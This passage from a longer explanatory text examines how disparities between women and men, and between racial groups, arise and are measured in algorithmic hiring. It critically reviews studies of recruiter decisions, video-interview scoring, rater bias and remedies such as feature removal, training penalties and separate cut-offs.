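At Jobindex, recruiters' decisions were more equal than the algorithm's ranking. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each vacancy, a recruiter could look through the 100 recommendations before searching the database, or go straight to the search. The portal hid candidates' names, photographs and genders from recruiters. The researchers inferred gender from first names where candidates hadn't stated it.

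| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- |
| Algorithm's top picks | 0.70 |
| Contacted when the recruiter skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted when the recruiter checked them: from the list | 0.79 |
| Contacted when the recruiter checked them: from later searches | 0.88 |
| Contacted when the recruiter checked them: overall | 0.85 |

An auditor who tested only the algorithm would report a ratio of 0.70, but the ratio was 0.81 or 0.85 when measured by who actually heard from a recruiter about a vacancy.

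The data only weakly support Kaya and Bogers's conclusion that the combination of human and algorithm was fairer than either alone. Recruiters decided for themselves when to check the recommendations, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the vacancies rather than the algorithm. The comparison between the algorithm's picks and the candidates recruiters contacted from its list is more convincing, because both start from the same recommendations.

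The reason recruiters narrowed the gap between men and women is less clear. The researchers think that closer attention to each candidate leads to fairer choices. When recruiters skipped the recommendations, the ratio was 0.69 for the candidates whose summaries they saw and 0.81 for those they contacted. A woman whose summary appeared on the screen was therefore about 17% more likely than a man to be contacted (0.81/0.69). Recruiters couldn't see gender directly, so another possible explanation is that the women in the results were better matches on average. This could happen if women had to be better matches than men to appear in the results, in which case the recruiters would have been correcting an error rather than trying to balance their lists.

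The overall figure also does not show differences between occupations. Women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories. In childcare, where most candidates are women, recruiters still contacted men at a higher rate than women.

To find out how an algorithm affects recruiters' decisions, an investigator has to randomize when they see its output. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, did this for four real technology jobs. All 1,108 candidates completed an interview with a language model, which rated their skills. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate either to a recruiter who saw only the résumé and a score based on it or to one who also saw the interview report. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had chosen whom then interviewed everyone on both shortlists.

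Recruiters who saw the report chose people with weaker résumé scores and stronger interview ratings, so it clearly influenced their decisions. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The standard error on the difference is 8.5 percentage points, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Two of the four researchers have ties to micro1, the company that makes the interviewer.

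This result concerns the quality of the shortlist, but the same design could also measure its balance between women and men. The investigator would compare the gap between women's and men's selection rates with and without the report. Any change in the gap would be an effect of showing the report. An employer could run this test without delaying anyone's application, but would need many more shortlisted candidates than one job provides, for the reasons given above.

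A hiring process can fail the four-fifths rule even if each of its steps passes, whether people or software make the final choice. If women are selected at 0.85 times the rate of men when the algorithm screens applicants, and again when recruiters choose among those who remain, the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

### Applicants who never receive a score

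Some people leave before the algorithm can assess them, so a check of its output misses them. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, 85% of applicants confirmed their interest when they only had to click a link, but 40% completed a recorded interview when asked to. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. The tool also failed to score 25 people who finished the interview, because their answers were too short.

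The impact ratio changes if it is calculated for everyone invited instead of only those who completed the interview. The figures imply that roughly 42% of the men and 37% of the women completed it. Among those the tool scored, men were 0.51 times as likely as women to reach the top tenth. Among everyone invited, the ratio was about 0.58, because a larger share of the women had already dropped out. The higher dropout rate among women partly offset the tool's preference for them, but it would have made the disparity worse if the tool had preferred men.

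In the trial by Aka and colleagues, about 75% of the people invited didn't complete the interview. Gender, education, experience and résumé quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, but completion rates could still differ substantially between groups. For example, if 28% of men and 22% of women completed an interview, gender would explain only about 0.5% of the variation. The women's completion rate would be 0.79 times the men's, so the process would be below the four-fifths threshold before the algorithm had scored anyone.

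## Can the analysis show where a disparity comes from?

An employer who finds a low impact ratio still doesn't know what to fix. The same ratio could result if women dropped out before the interview, if raters marked them down in the training data, or if the software misread their faces. Booth and colleagues distinguish the manifestation of a disparity, which the employer has measured, from its source, which the employer has not found. A disparity at one stage shows only that its source lies at that stage or an earlier one.

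Comparing stages can narrow down where a disparity comes from. In the 511-student study, women's lead over men on hireability was 0.26 standard deviations wider in the model's scores than in the raters'. The top-10% rule can't have caused that increase, because it is applied after the scoring. But the study took no measurements between the recordings and the predictions, so the cause could be how women and men behaved on camera, how the software turned their behaviour into numbers, or how the model combined those numbers. The smaller lead in the raters' scores could be a real difference or an error by the raters.

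### The links between a person and a score

*A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* breaks the process of scoring a person into smaller steps. It builds on the *lens model*, which the psychologist Brunswik published in 1956 to explain how people judge one another. In this model, a trait shows in someone's behaviour, and an observer infers the trait from what she sees. Replacing the observer with software adds more places where errors can occur.

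Suppose a company trains software to score extraversion from video interviews, with a personality questionnaire as ground truth. A difference between women and men could enter at five links:

| Link | Example of a problem | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | The questionnaire asks about activities that are more common among men | Check the questionnaire for measurement bias |
| Construct as it appears in the interview | Women hold back more in interviews than elsewhere | Have observers rate how extraverted people seem in the interview |
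| Behaviour | Women smile more than equally extraverted men | Have people count the smiles |
| Feature computing | The software misses more of one group's smiles | Compare its counts with people's counts |
| Use of features | The model weights smiles differently for women and men | Remove the smile features and see whether the gap changes |

The interview is a separate link because people behave differently in interviews than among friends. A company can avoid this problem by using observers' ratings of the interview as ground truth, as in the 511-student study, but the ground truth then depends on the observers' judgment.

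Tay and colleagues suggest matching the two groups on ground truth and then testing the links in order to find the one responsible. An investigator would first check the questionnaire, then pick matched samples of 100 women and 100 men. Suppose the model still scores the women 0.4 standard deviations higher on extraversion. Observers find the two groups equally extraverted in their interviews, so she moves on to behaviour. Human raters count 12 smiles per interview for women and 8 for men, and the software's counts match. When she removes the smile features and retrains the model, the gap falls to 0.1. Most of the gap apparently came from the model treating women's extra smiles as extra extraversion.

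Real cases would rarely be this clear. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on a standardised gap is about ±0.28. If four links each added 0.1, the investigator could clear all four and never find the source of the total gap of 0.4. To measure each link's contribution to within 0.1, she would need nearly 800 matched women and 800 matched men.

People can also count only a few kinds of behaviour reliably, while the students' model had thousands of features. Removing features from the model is quicker, but can mislead when features overlap. If vocal pitch and another voice measurement both reveal gender, removing either one alone may leave the gap unchanged, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that neither matters unless she also removes them together.

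Tay and colleagues present the procedure partly as an illustration, and expect that better methods will estimate several sources of disparity at once. For now, the procedure is probably most useful as a list of places to look for the source of a disparity.

### Can a trained model be a source of bias?

Booth and colleagues rule out a fixed, trained model as a source of bias, but make an exception for models that keep learning from their earlier predictions. A year later, five of the same six researchers listed training among the sources of bias in the conceptual framework. They were referring specifically to models that use different features for different groups, or that weight or transform the same features differently, for example by rescaling women's and men's features separately before training.

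A simple case shows what each position leaves out. Suppose women's hireability shows only in their words and men's only in their tone of voice. The software measures both perfectly, and the raters make no mistakes. Words and voice are unrelated to each other, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The training sample is 80% women. A least-squares model then learns

predicted score = average + 0.8 × words + 0.2 × voice

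The correlation with ground truth is 0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.97, among women. Among men it is 0.2 / √(0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.24. Other ways of training give different results:

| Training | Correlation, women | Correlation, men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, 80% women | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| One model, 50% women | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A separate model for each group | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In all three rows, everyone's data are equally good, so an investigator who looked only for faulty recordings or ratings would find nothing wrong. Booth and colleagues are right that the finished model treats identical features identically. But this doesn't help much in diagnosing the accuracy gap, because training on a different mix of people, or training two models, would remove it.

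The case doesn't fit the framework's definition of training bias either. The 80% model applies the same weights to everyone, so Tay and colleagues would attribute its errors to unequal groups in the training sample, which they class as a problem with the data. By their definition, the biased training is in the last row, even though every score there is perfect. They reason that using two models means measuring people by different standards, much like giving women and men different test questions.

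They acknowledge the tension and note that different words may express the same trait in different groups. To find a cause, it seems more useful to ask which change would remove the disparity than whether the model or the data is at fault. At least two changes would do so here, and the one that produces equal accuracy with a single model makes the scores much less accurate for women.

### When the raters are wrong

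Biased raters are the most serious problem for the method because the prediction-stage tests all rely on the ground truth. If raters mark women down and the model learns to do the same, the model will still pass these tests.

Suppose hireability has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 among both women and men, but the raters take half a point off every woman's score. One model reproduces the ratings exactly, and another somehow predicts true hireability.

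| | Model that copies the raters | Model that predicts true hireability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women's average score | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Men's average score | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Score gap in the ratings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score gap in the predictions | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same score for women and men with equal ratings? | Yes | No, women score 0.5 higher |
| Impact ratio for a top-10% shortlist | 0.41 | 1.0 |

The prediction-stage tests clear the biased model and flag the accurate one, which appears to favour women. The other two stages offer some protection because their main measures don't use the ratings. The biased model can apply the raters' penalty only if its features reveal gender, so group predictability would be high, and its impact ratio is far below 0.8. But both warnings would also appear if men really were more hireable, so an investigator can't use them to determine whether the raters are at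 fault.

Yes-or-no labels have the same problem. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models a biased hiring manager or committee that labels some qualified members of one group as unqualified. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are qualified, and the committee wrongly rejects 40% of the qualified women. A model that copies the committee's labels selects 30 women and 50 men. Measured against those labels, it finds every qualified person in both groups and so satisfies equal opportunity, even though it finds only 60% of the women who are actually qualified.

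A measured gap can even shrink while the real one grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows this with software that marks out objects in pictures. The researchers deliberately corrupted labels so they could compare the software's output with both the corrupted and the clean versions. When they raised the level of corruption in a set of face photographs from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% measured against the clean ones. This comparison isn't possible for interviews, because there are no clean labels for hireability.

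Biased ratings would also mislead anyone who used the matching procedure. If raters take half a point off women's scores, a woman and a man both rated 5 are not equally hireable. Her true score is 5.5, so she will tend to show more signs of competence in the interview. The investigator would conclude that women display more competence than equally hireable men, and might follow the framework's suggestion to exclude behaviour that differs between matched groups. Excluding that behaviour would remove the best evidence that the raters had underrated women.

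### Are interview ratings biased?

There is good reason to suspect bias in the human ratings. *To Trust, or Not to Trust* (Leong, Roohr and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which interviewers were less likely to hire people who were older, less attractive or of a different race from their own. In a 2016 study of mock interviews, Muralidhar and colleagues found that automated scores favoured men, and attributed the difference to gender stereotypes among the raters.

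Leong and colleagues looked for such effects in 1,887 recorded answers from mock interviews for an office job. Five raters scored each answer. Two other people labelled each interviewee's gender, race, age, weight, attractiveness, accent and any facial stigma, along with how much of the room was visible and what was on the wall. The researchers then trained models to predict, from these labels alone, whether an answer scored above the median.

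A random forest that used appearance and wallpaper achieved an F1 score of 0.74. A neural network that used features of the recordings scored 0.73, and calling every answer above average would have scored 0.68. Appearance and wallpaper seem to have predicted the ratings about as well as the interviews did.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Each person answered eight questions, and the same people appeared in the training and test data, so a random forest can identify someone by an unusual combination of labels and predict the same result as for her other answers. Logistic regression, which gives each label a single weight and is much worse at memorising combinations, scored only 0.57. Leong and colleagues note that their results might not hold for new interviewees, and that some labels could stand in for relevant traits.

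*Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring* (Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues, 2022) studied the raters instead. In the study, 926 people in the United States and 1,133 in India each rated three interviews from a pool of 100 job seekers, as text, audio or video. In both countries, raters were more willing to hire if they said they trusted their feelings when making decisions, or if they always sought the best option rather than a good-enough one.

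But these results concern general generosity rather than favouritism, and a rater who is generous to everyone creates measurement bias only if she sees more applicants from one group. Only 317 of the participants in India passed the survey's attention checks, although the researchers found the same results with and without the others. Two of the five authors worked for the company that supplied the interviews and the scoring software.

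When the researchers compared the software's scores with the ratings, the equal opportunity metric favoured women, regardless of the raters' country or the format they used. Either the software overrates women or the raters underrate them, and the comparison can't show which.

An experiment could provide better evidence. Leong and colleagues suggest showing raters an avatar that copies an interviewee's expressions but not her appearance. Other raters would watch the original video, which contains the same answers. A change in the rating gap between two groups of interviewees would show how much appearance had affected it.

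### Checking the raters

The usual precautions for making ratings trustworthy before training a model on them, such as rater training and diverse panels, should reduce errors that vary from rater to rater but do much less about errors that raters share. A diverse panel helps only if its members have different prejudices. If three raters all take half a point off women's ratings, the women's average ratings will be half a point too low, and the raters can still agree very closely.

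Tay and colleagues also recommend testing the rating scale. If a scale has several items, such as punctuality and attention to detail, an investigator can check whether women and men with the same total tend to get the same score on each item. This test can detect a penalty that raters apply to women only on punctuality. But if raters take half a point off women's scores on every item, women and men with the same total will still have similar item scores, and the test will miss the bias.

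*FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023) describes an algorithm that detects biased labels, such as ratings, and changes them. On artificial data with known correct labels, 86.7% of its changes were right, compared with 71.9% for a simpler model. On real data about income, credit and criminal defendants, it raised the impact ratio by as much as 54.2%. Nobody knows how many of those changes were right, because a higher impact ratio doesn't show that the new labels are more accurate.

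An outside measure of candidates' quality would help most. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that researchers often mention label bias but rarely measure it. The paper adapts signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separately measures how well raters distinguish strong candidates from weak ones and how strict the raters are. If raters distinguish equally well among women and among men, but fail a larger share of the women who later prove capable than of the men who do, they are probably holding women to a higher standard.

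Job performance is the obvious outside measure in hiring, but employers see it only for people they hired, and the supervisors who judge it may have the same prejudices as the raters.

Tay and colleagues argue that psychologists could never compare groups if nobody could establish that a measure was close to unbiased, a conclusion they find untenable. This is a fair answer to complete scepticism, but it doesn't show that any particular set of ratings is sound. An employer should ask the vendor for evidence about the raters it used, and give little weight to prediction-stage tests if the vendor has none.

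### Changing one step at a time

Investigators can learn more about the software itself by removing or replacing one step, running everything again and seeing whose results change. The comparison of human and software transcripts in the tutoring study worked this way.

In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) applied the idea systematically to 37 machine-learning pipelines. None involved hiring; they predicted outcomes such as credit risk, income and survival on the *Titanic*. The researchers trained each pipeline with and without a given step, then looked only at people whose prediction changed. If the step moved a larger share of one group towards the good outcome, or a smaller share towards the bad one, it favoured that group. They used several measures of this kind and ran each experiment ten times.

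In one credit-risk pipeline, a step that kept only the most predictive features reclassified 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men from good risks to bad, so it favoured women. In the finished pipeline, the shares of women and men approved differed by only 0.5 percentage points. Without its two data-processing steps, the difference was 11.7 points in favour of men. The feature-selection step offset a disparity from elsewhere. An auditor who saw only the final result would have missed both effects, and a developer who removed the step because it was biased would have made the outcome less equal.

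In these pipelines, deleting everyone with a missing value tended to introduce bias, while filling in an average or typical value was fairer. An interview system could have the same problem if it discards recordings with poor sound and one group has worse microphones.

A step's effect can depend on the steps that follow it. Rescaling the features favoured one group when the pipeline used a random forest and the other group when it used a method that compares each person with similar people. So a vendor can't test a step once and label it fair for every system.

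An investigator also needs a good guess about which step to test. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) gave 37 students a lecture on how choices at each step can cause harm, then asked groups of them to explain a harm in a field of their choice. All had taken a machine-learning course, but many struggled to name a plausible cause or a matching remedy. One group blamed a child-welfare tool's harm to Black families on its use of only three racial categories, but didn't explain how this would cause the harm. This was a single half-hour classroom exercise, so professionals with more time might do better.

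Trying every option is slow. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of the lender Upstart that began in 2020, after the civil rights organisation NAACP raised concerns about its model. Investigators found that the model approved Black and white applicants at different rates, then trained alternatives with many combinations of features. They found one that was less discriminatory but less accurate. By the time they finished, Upstart had updated its model.

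*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) addresses how to locate disparate impact in applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to manage applications.

### Systems with parts from several companies

These experiments require someone who can run the whole system and change its parts. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, argue that in hiring, often nobody can do this. One company may supply the program that reads résumés and another the program that ranks them, while the employer sets the cut-off. The combination may discriminate even if each part looks unbiased on its own.

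Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed research and laws rather than testing a system, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a résumé-reading program drops one job from the records of a fifth of women and a fifth of men. Its maker reports no bias because the error rates are equal. But the men mostly lose old summer jobs, while the women mostly lose recent part-time ones. The ranking program's maker tested it on complete résumés and also found no gap. That program takes off 1 point for a missing recent job and 0.1 for a missing old one, so the missing jobs lower women's scores more on average.

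Women lose an average of 0.2 points from the two programs combined, and men lose 0.02. Replacing the reader with one that makes no mistakes would remove this gap, and so would replacing the ranker with one that values all jobs equally. A step-removal experiment would therefore show that both products contribute to the gap, and each maker could reasonably blame the other.

According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, vendors treat their methods as trade secrets and often don't know how customers use their products, while employers can't inspect what they buy. They conclude that even if everyone cooperated, no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. This may be too pessimistic, because an employer could swap in another résumé reader and compare the rankings without reading the vendor's code. It would need permission to run the parts separately, which it could ask for in the contract.

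Tracing a disparity gets harder with time, because vendors update their programs and employers move their cut-offs, often without keeping the old versions or settings. If a rejected applicant complains a year later, the system that rejected her may no longer exist. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend recording which version and settings produced each decision. To run the experiment again, an investigator would also need the vendors to keep the old versions in working order.

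## What happens at the other stages when bias is removed at one?

A developer can sometimes reduce a disparity without knowing where it comes from. She can remove features that reveal gender, change how she trains the model or advise employers to use the scores differently, and then repeat the checks at all three stages. The 733-participant study tested two remedies at the feature stage. One hid gender in some features but barely changed the scores or the shortlist. The other reduced the disparity at all three stages but made the model less accurate.

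### How the study worked

Booth and colleagues recruited mostly upper-level undergraduates, who answered six questions for a general managerial job. Trained raters, usually four, judged whether they would recommend hiring each person and whether that person would do the job well. The average of these ratings served as the ground truth.

To isolate the bias that machine learning adds, the researchers first removed the gender gap from the ratings. They kept all 262 men and chose 262 of the 465 women so that the two groups' average ratings differed by at most 0.05 standard deviations. Selecting the top 10% by these ratings gives an impact ratio of 1.0.

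They then trained random forests on four sets of features: verbal (about 5,653 features), vocal (125), visual (250) and all of these combined. Each set had three versions:

- **Baseline.** The researchers standardised each feature across all participants, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.
- **Standardised within gender.** They did the same separately for women and men, so each woman's pitch, for example, was measured against the women's average.
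- **Gender-revealing features removed.** They trained a model to guess gender, deleted the ten features it relied on most, and repeated this until none were left. They then used whichever set had come closest to an AUROC of 0.5.

These results are averages over 100 runs of each version, with a new split between training and test participants each time. A positive accuracy gap means the predictions were more accurate for women.

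| Features | Version | Correlation with ratings | Group predictability (AUROC) | Accuracy gap | Impact ratio, top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal | Baseline | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Verbal | Standardised within gender | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Verbal | Features removed | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Vocal | Baseline | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Vocal | Standardised within gender | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
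| Vocal | Features removed | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Visual | Baseline | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Visual | Standardised within gender | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Visual | Features removed | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Combined | Baseline | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Combined | Standardised within gender | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Combined | Features removed | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

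Only three of the impact ratios (0.52, 0.60 and 0.76) are clearly below the roughly 0.82 we would expect from picking 52 of these people at random.

Repeating the training 100 times shows how much the results vary between training runs, but not how much they would vary with different participants. With 262 people in each group, the margin of error on an accuracy gap is roughly ±0.15, so even the visual model's gap might not appear in another sample.

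### Revealing gender without an unequal shortlist

The vocal features revealed gender almost perfectly, mainly through pitch, yet the shortlist passed the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.87. This is probably because the matching gave women and men the same average rating, so a model couldn't become more accurate by scoring one gender higher.

That protection would disappear if the ratings differed by gender. In the earlier least-squares model, the predicted gap is d / R when the features fully reveal gender, and R is about 0.35 for the vocal model. A rating gap of 0.11, like the one for hireability in the 511-student study, would therefore become a predicted gap of about 0.31, which is more than enough to violate the four-fifths rule at a 10% cut-off.

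The visual features revealed less about gender than the vocal ones (0.79), but their impact ratio was much worse, at 0.52, which corresponds to about 34 people of one gender and 18 of the other. Hiding gender may even make this kind of problem harder to correct. If women smile more than equally hireable men, a model that can't distinguish women from men will overrate women because it can't discount their extra smiles. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the combined features also revealed gender almost perfectly and their ratio was only 0.76.

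### Hiding gender without equalising the scores

Standardising the visual features within gender reduced group predictability from 0.79 to 0.58. But the accuracy gap stayed at about 0.15, and the impact ratio rose only to 0.60.

The accuracy gap is the easier result to explain. Standardising within gender doesn't change how women rank among themselves on any feature, or how men rank among themselves. If facial expressions predict the ratings better for women than for men before standardising, they still will afterwards.

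The shortlist can stay unequal because standardising each feature separately doesn't equalise their combinations. Suppose a model adds up two features, smiling and nodding. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both genders, and neither on its own gives any information about gender. Women who smile a lot also tend to nod a lot (a correlation of 0.8), but the link is much weaker among men (0.2). The total then has a standard deviation of 1.90 among women and 1.55 among men. If the totals follow bell curves and equal numbers of women and men apply, a top-10% shortlist includes 12.3% of the women and 7.8% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.63.

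### Why standardising made words more revealing

Standardising the verbal features within gender was meant to lower group predictability, but raised it from 0.73 to 0.99. Booth and colleagues say this is consistent with known differences in how women and men use language. But those differences were also present in the baseline, so they don't explain the increase.

A more likely reason is that most people never say most of the words. Suppose women say "team" twice on average and men 1.5 times, both with a standard deviation of 2. A woman who never says it gets a standardised value of (0 − 2)/2 = −1, and a man who never says it gets (0 − 1.5)/2 = −0.75. Both had a 0 before standardising. A model can now distinguish them by this one word, and the same can happen with thousands of other words. Vocal pitch doesn't have this problem, because hardly any two people have exactly the same pitch.

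The leak did no visible harm here, since the verbal model's accuracy gap and impact ratio barely changed. If the ratings had been unequal, the model could have used the leaked information to reproduce the inequality. Standardising within gender also requires the employer to know every applicant's gender, and US law bans adjusting scores by group in hiring. Booth and colleagues advise against the method.

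### What removing features achieved

Removing gender-revealing features from the combined model cut the accuracy gap from 0.09 to 0.00 and raised the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.87. On a shortlist of 52, that rise means replacing about two people. The correlation between the scores and the ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.38. If both follow bell curves, the people on the shortlist would be rated about 0.67 standard deviations above average, down from 0.81.

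The visual model's impact ratio improved from 0.52 to 0.80, but random selection gives about the same ratio. The article reports that this version of the model kept 0 of its 250 features. A model with no features would give everyone practically the same score, so the correlation of 0.07 and the accuracy gap of 0.15 suggest that it kept a few. Either way, it was scoring people almost at random.

Only 8 of the vocal model's 125 features remained, and its correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.11. Much of the vocal information about hireability may have been related to gender. But removing 94% of any set of features could lower the correlation substantially, so a better test would compare this result with removing 117 vocal features at random.

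The reduced combined model was therefore almost entirely verbal, with about 3,760 verbal features and 8 vocal ones. Its improvement came partly from removing the facial features and most of the vocal ones. A developer could have done that with less work by using the verbal baseline, which has a correlation of 0.45, an accuracy gap of 0.04 and the same impact ratio of 0.87.

Booth and colleagues nevertheless prefer the reduced versions of the verbal or combined models, because the verbal baseline still reveals gender to some extent (0.73). For applicants like these, the unreduced verbal model seems the better choice, since it is more accurate and its shortlist is just as equal. The case for removing more features is stronger if the developer expects to train on ratings that differ by gender, because a model could then use the remaining gender information to predict them.

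### Penalising group differences during training

In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023) compared removing features with reducing bias during model training, using 32,989 recorded interviews from real applicants for teaching jobs. All five authors worked for HireVue. The ground truth was a rating of teaching quality for the 13,518 people who were hired, and the features came only from the words of the interview answers.

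Black teachers' ratings averaged 0.44 standard deviations lower than White teachers'. A model trained in the normal way widened the gap to 0.62. Rottman and colleagues then removed features 100 at a time, starting with those that contributed most to group differences relative to how much they helped prediction.

Their alternative was to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total cost = prediction error + α × size of the weights + β × group differences

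The middle term is a common safeguard against learning chance patterns. The last term is the squared distance between each group's average score and the overall average, summed over the gender, race and age groups. A larger β brings the averages closer together but lowers accuracy.

| Model | Correlation with performance rating | Black–White score gap | Overprediction for Black teachers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
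| Original | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 features removed | 0.51 | −0.34 | 0.29 |
| 4,000 features removed | 0.42 | −0.07 | 0.42 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.33 |
| Penalty, β = 100 | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

For the same reduction in the gap, the penalty reduced accuracy less than removing features did. Removing a feature is the same as setting its weight to zero, while a penalty can also shrink the weight slightly or offset it with another. After a feature is removed, the model can also still reproduce the gap using the remaining features.

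This remedy does reduce bias at the decision stage. If scores follow bell curves and equal numbers of Black and White applicants apply, narrowing the gap from 0.62 to 0.05 raises the impact ratio for a top-10% shortlist from about 0.33 to 0.92.

But it worsens the result of another check at the prediction stage. The last column shows how much, in standard deviations, a single prediction line for everyone overstates Black teachers' ratings compared with White teachers'. This overstatement triples as the score gap closes. Rottman and colleagues point out that whether this is desirable depends on why the ratings differed. If the raters were biased against Black teachers, the new scores may be closer to the truth than the ratings; otherwise, the scores now hide a real difference. We can't tell which is true from the data because they include no other measure of teaching quality.

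Changing the training data instead of the cost function seems to achieve less. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) describes tests on 2,501 applicants in which researchers counted some highly rated minority applicants more than once to remove the gap from the training data. The resulting models had only slightly less adverse impact and tended to be less accurate. This can happen because the features can create a gap themselves. In the 733-participant study, the visual model's features alone produced an impact ratio of 0.52, even though the ratings in its training data had no gender gap.

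### Rejected for having short hair

The training penalty uses group membership while the model learns, but not when it scores applicants. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such methods can penalise people for irrelevant traits.

The researchers' main example is a simulated employer that has always hired on work experience. The men average 11 years and the women 5, so the employer hires far more men. The women also have longer hair, which has never affected hiring. The researchers trained a model to predict these decisions while equalising the hiring rates of women and men. Since the model couldn't use gender when it made decisions, it raised the scores of applicants with long hair.

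The rates were nearly equal, but the model rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old process would have hired. It also accepted some long-haired men whom the old process would have rejected for having too little experience. Accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

The researchers found a milder version of this in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. Admission rates for women and men were almost the same, so they created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained one model with a constraint on the gender difference and one without it. Among the test applicants, the constraint changed 43 decisions from admit to reject. Five of those rejected were women, whose other characteristics (such as country and research interests) the model associated with men.

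Something similar may have happened to the applicants for teaching jobs. Rottman and colleagues list the weights of several features as the penalty increases, and one weight changes from negative to positive. That feature now raises applicants' scores instead of lowering them, because this narrows the gap between groups. The change helps applicants from a higher-scoring group who have the feature, but not applicants from a lower-scoring group who lack it.

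### Changing the cut-off instead

Lipton and colleagues prefer to leave the model unchanged and use a different cut-off for each group. They prove that no other method is more accurate for given selection rates. To see why, suppose a rule selects ten women, but not the ten who are most likely to be qualified. Replacing one of the selected women with an unselected woman who is more likely to be qualified raises the expected accuracy, and the rule still selects ten women. The best rule therefore takes the top of each group's ranking, which is what separate cut-offs do.

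For the master's applicants, the constrained model raised the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.78. Separate cut-offs raised it slightly more at the same accuracy, and could bring it to about 1.0 while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, which they won't be if the raters were biased. Separate cut-offs can still work, for example when raters take half a point off every woman's score. The women then remain in the right order among themselves, so selecting the top 10% of each group finds the same people as unbiased ratings would.

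A *score band* is a decision-stage remedy that doesn't use group membership. The employer treats everyone within a range of scores as equal and chooses among them in some other way. To compare the two remedies, suppose an employer selects 10% of all applicants in the earlier bell-curve example, where women's scores average 0.37 standard deviations higher than men's.

| Rule | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | Average score of those selected |
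| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cut-off | 13.2% | 6.8% | 0.52 | 1.78 |
| Band: draw at random from the top 25% | 12.3% | 7.7% | 0.62 | 1.29 |
| Separate cut-offs | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 | 1.75 |

The last column is in standard deviations above the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Separate cut-offs remove the disparity and barely reduce predicted hireability, while the band reduces it a lot and still fails the four-fifths rule. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the band would have to include more than half of all applicants. Drawing at random from a band makes sense only if the employer thinks the score differences within it are mostly noise.

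Neither rule changes the scores, so the accuracy gap and the score gap stay the same. Lipton and colleagues see this as an advantage, because everyone still knows what the scores estimate and can argue separately about how to use them. It is also a limitation, because if speech recognition has garbled some women's answers, separate cut-offs will let more women through, but not necessarily the ones whose answers it garbled.

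### Other remedies for interviews and résumés

Some developers try to choose better features from the start. In *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020) scored social skills such as confidence for 810 jobseekers from several countries, including the US, the UK and India. Five experts chose which facial movements could plausibly indicate each skill. The researchers compressed the vocal features with a method designed to represent every combination of race and gender about equally well, which targets deficiency rather than leaks.

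This simpler model matched a deep-learning model on two of three skills. Differences in error between groups were small, apart from one borderline difference by race. All three researchers worked for an assessment company.

The assessment company Sapia.ai took a similar approach to written interviews. Its article *Identifying and mitigating ethnicity bias in structured interview responses* reports that models predicted ethnicity less accurately from 21 scores for qualities such as personality and communication skills than from the raw text of more than 300,000 candidates' answers. The article gives no figures and doesn't compare the resulting shortlists. The visual features in the 733-participant study are a reason not to assume that the shortlists would also be more equal.

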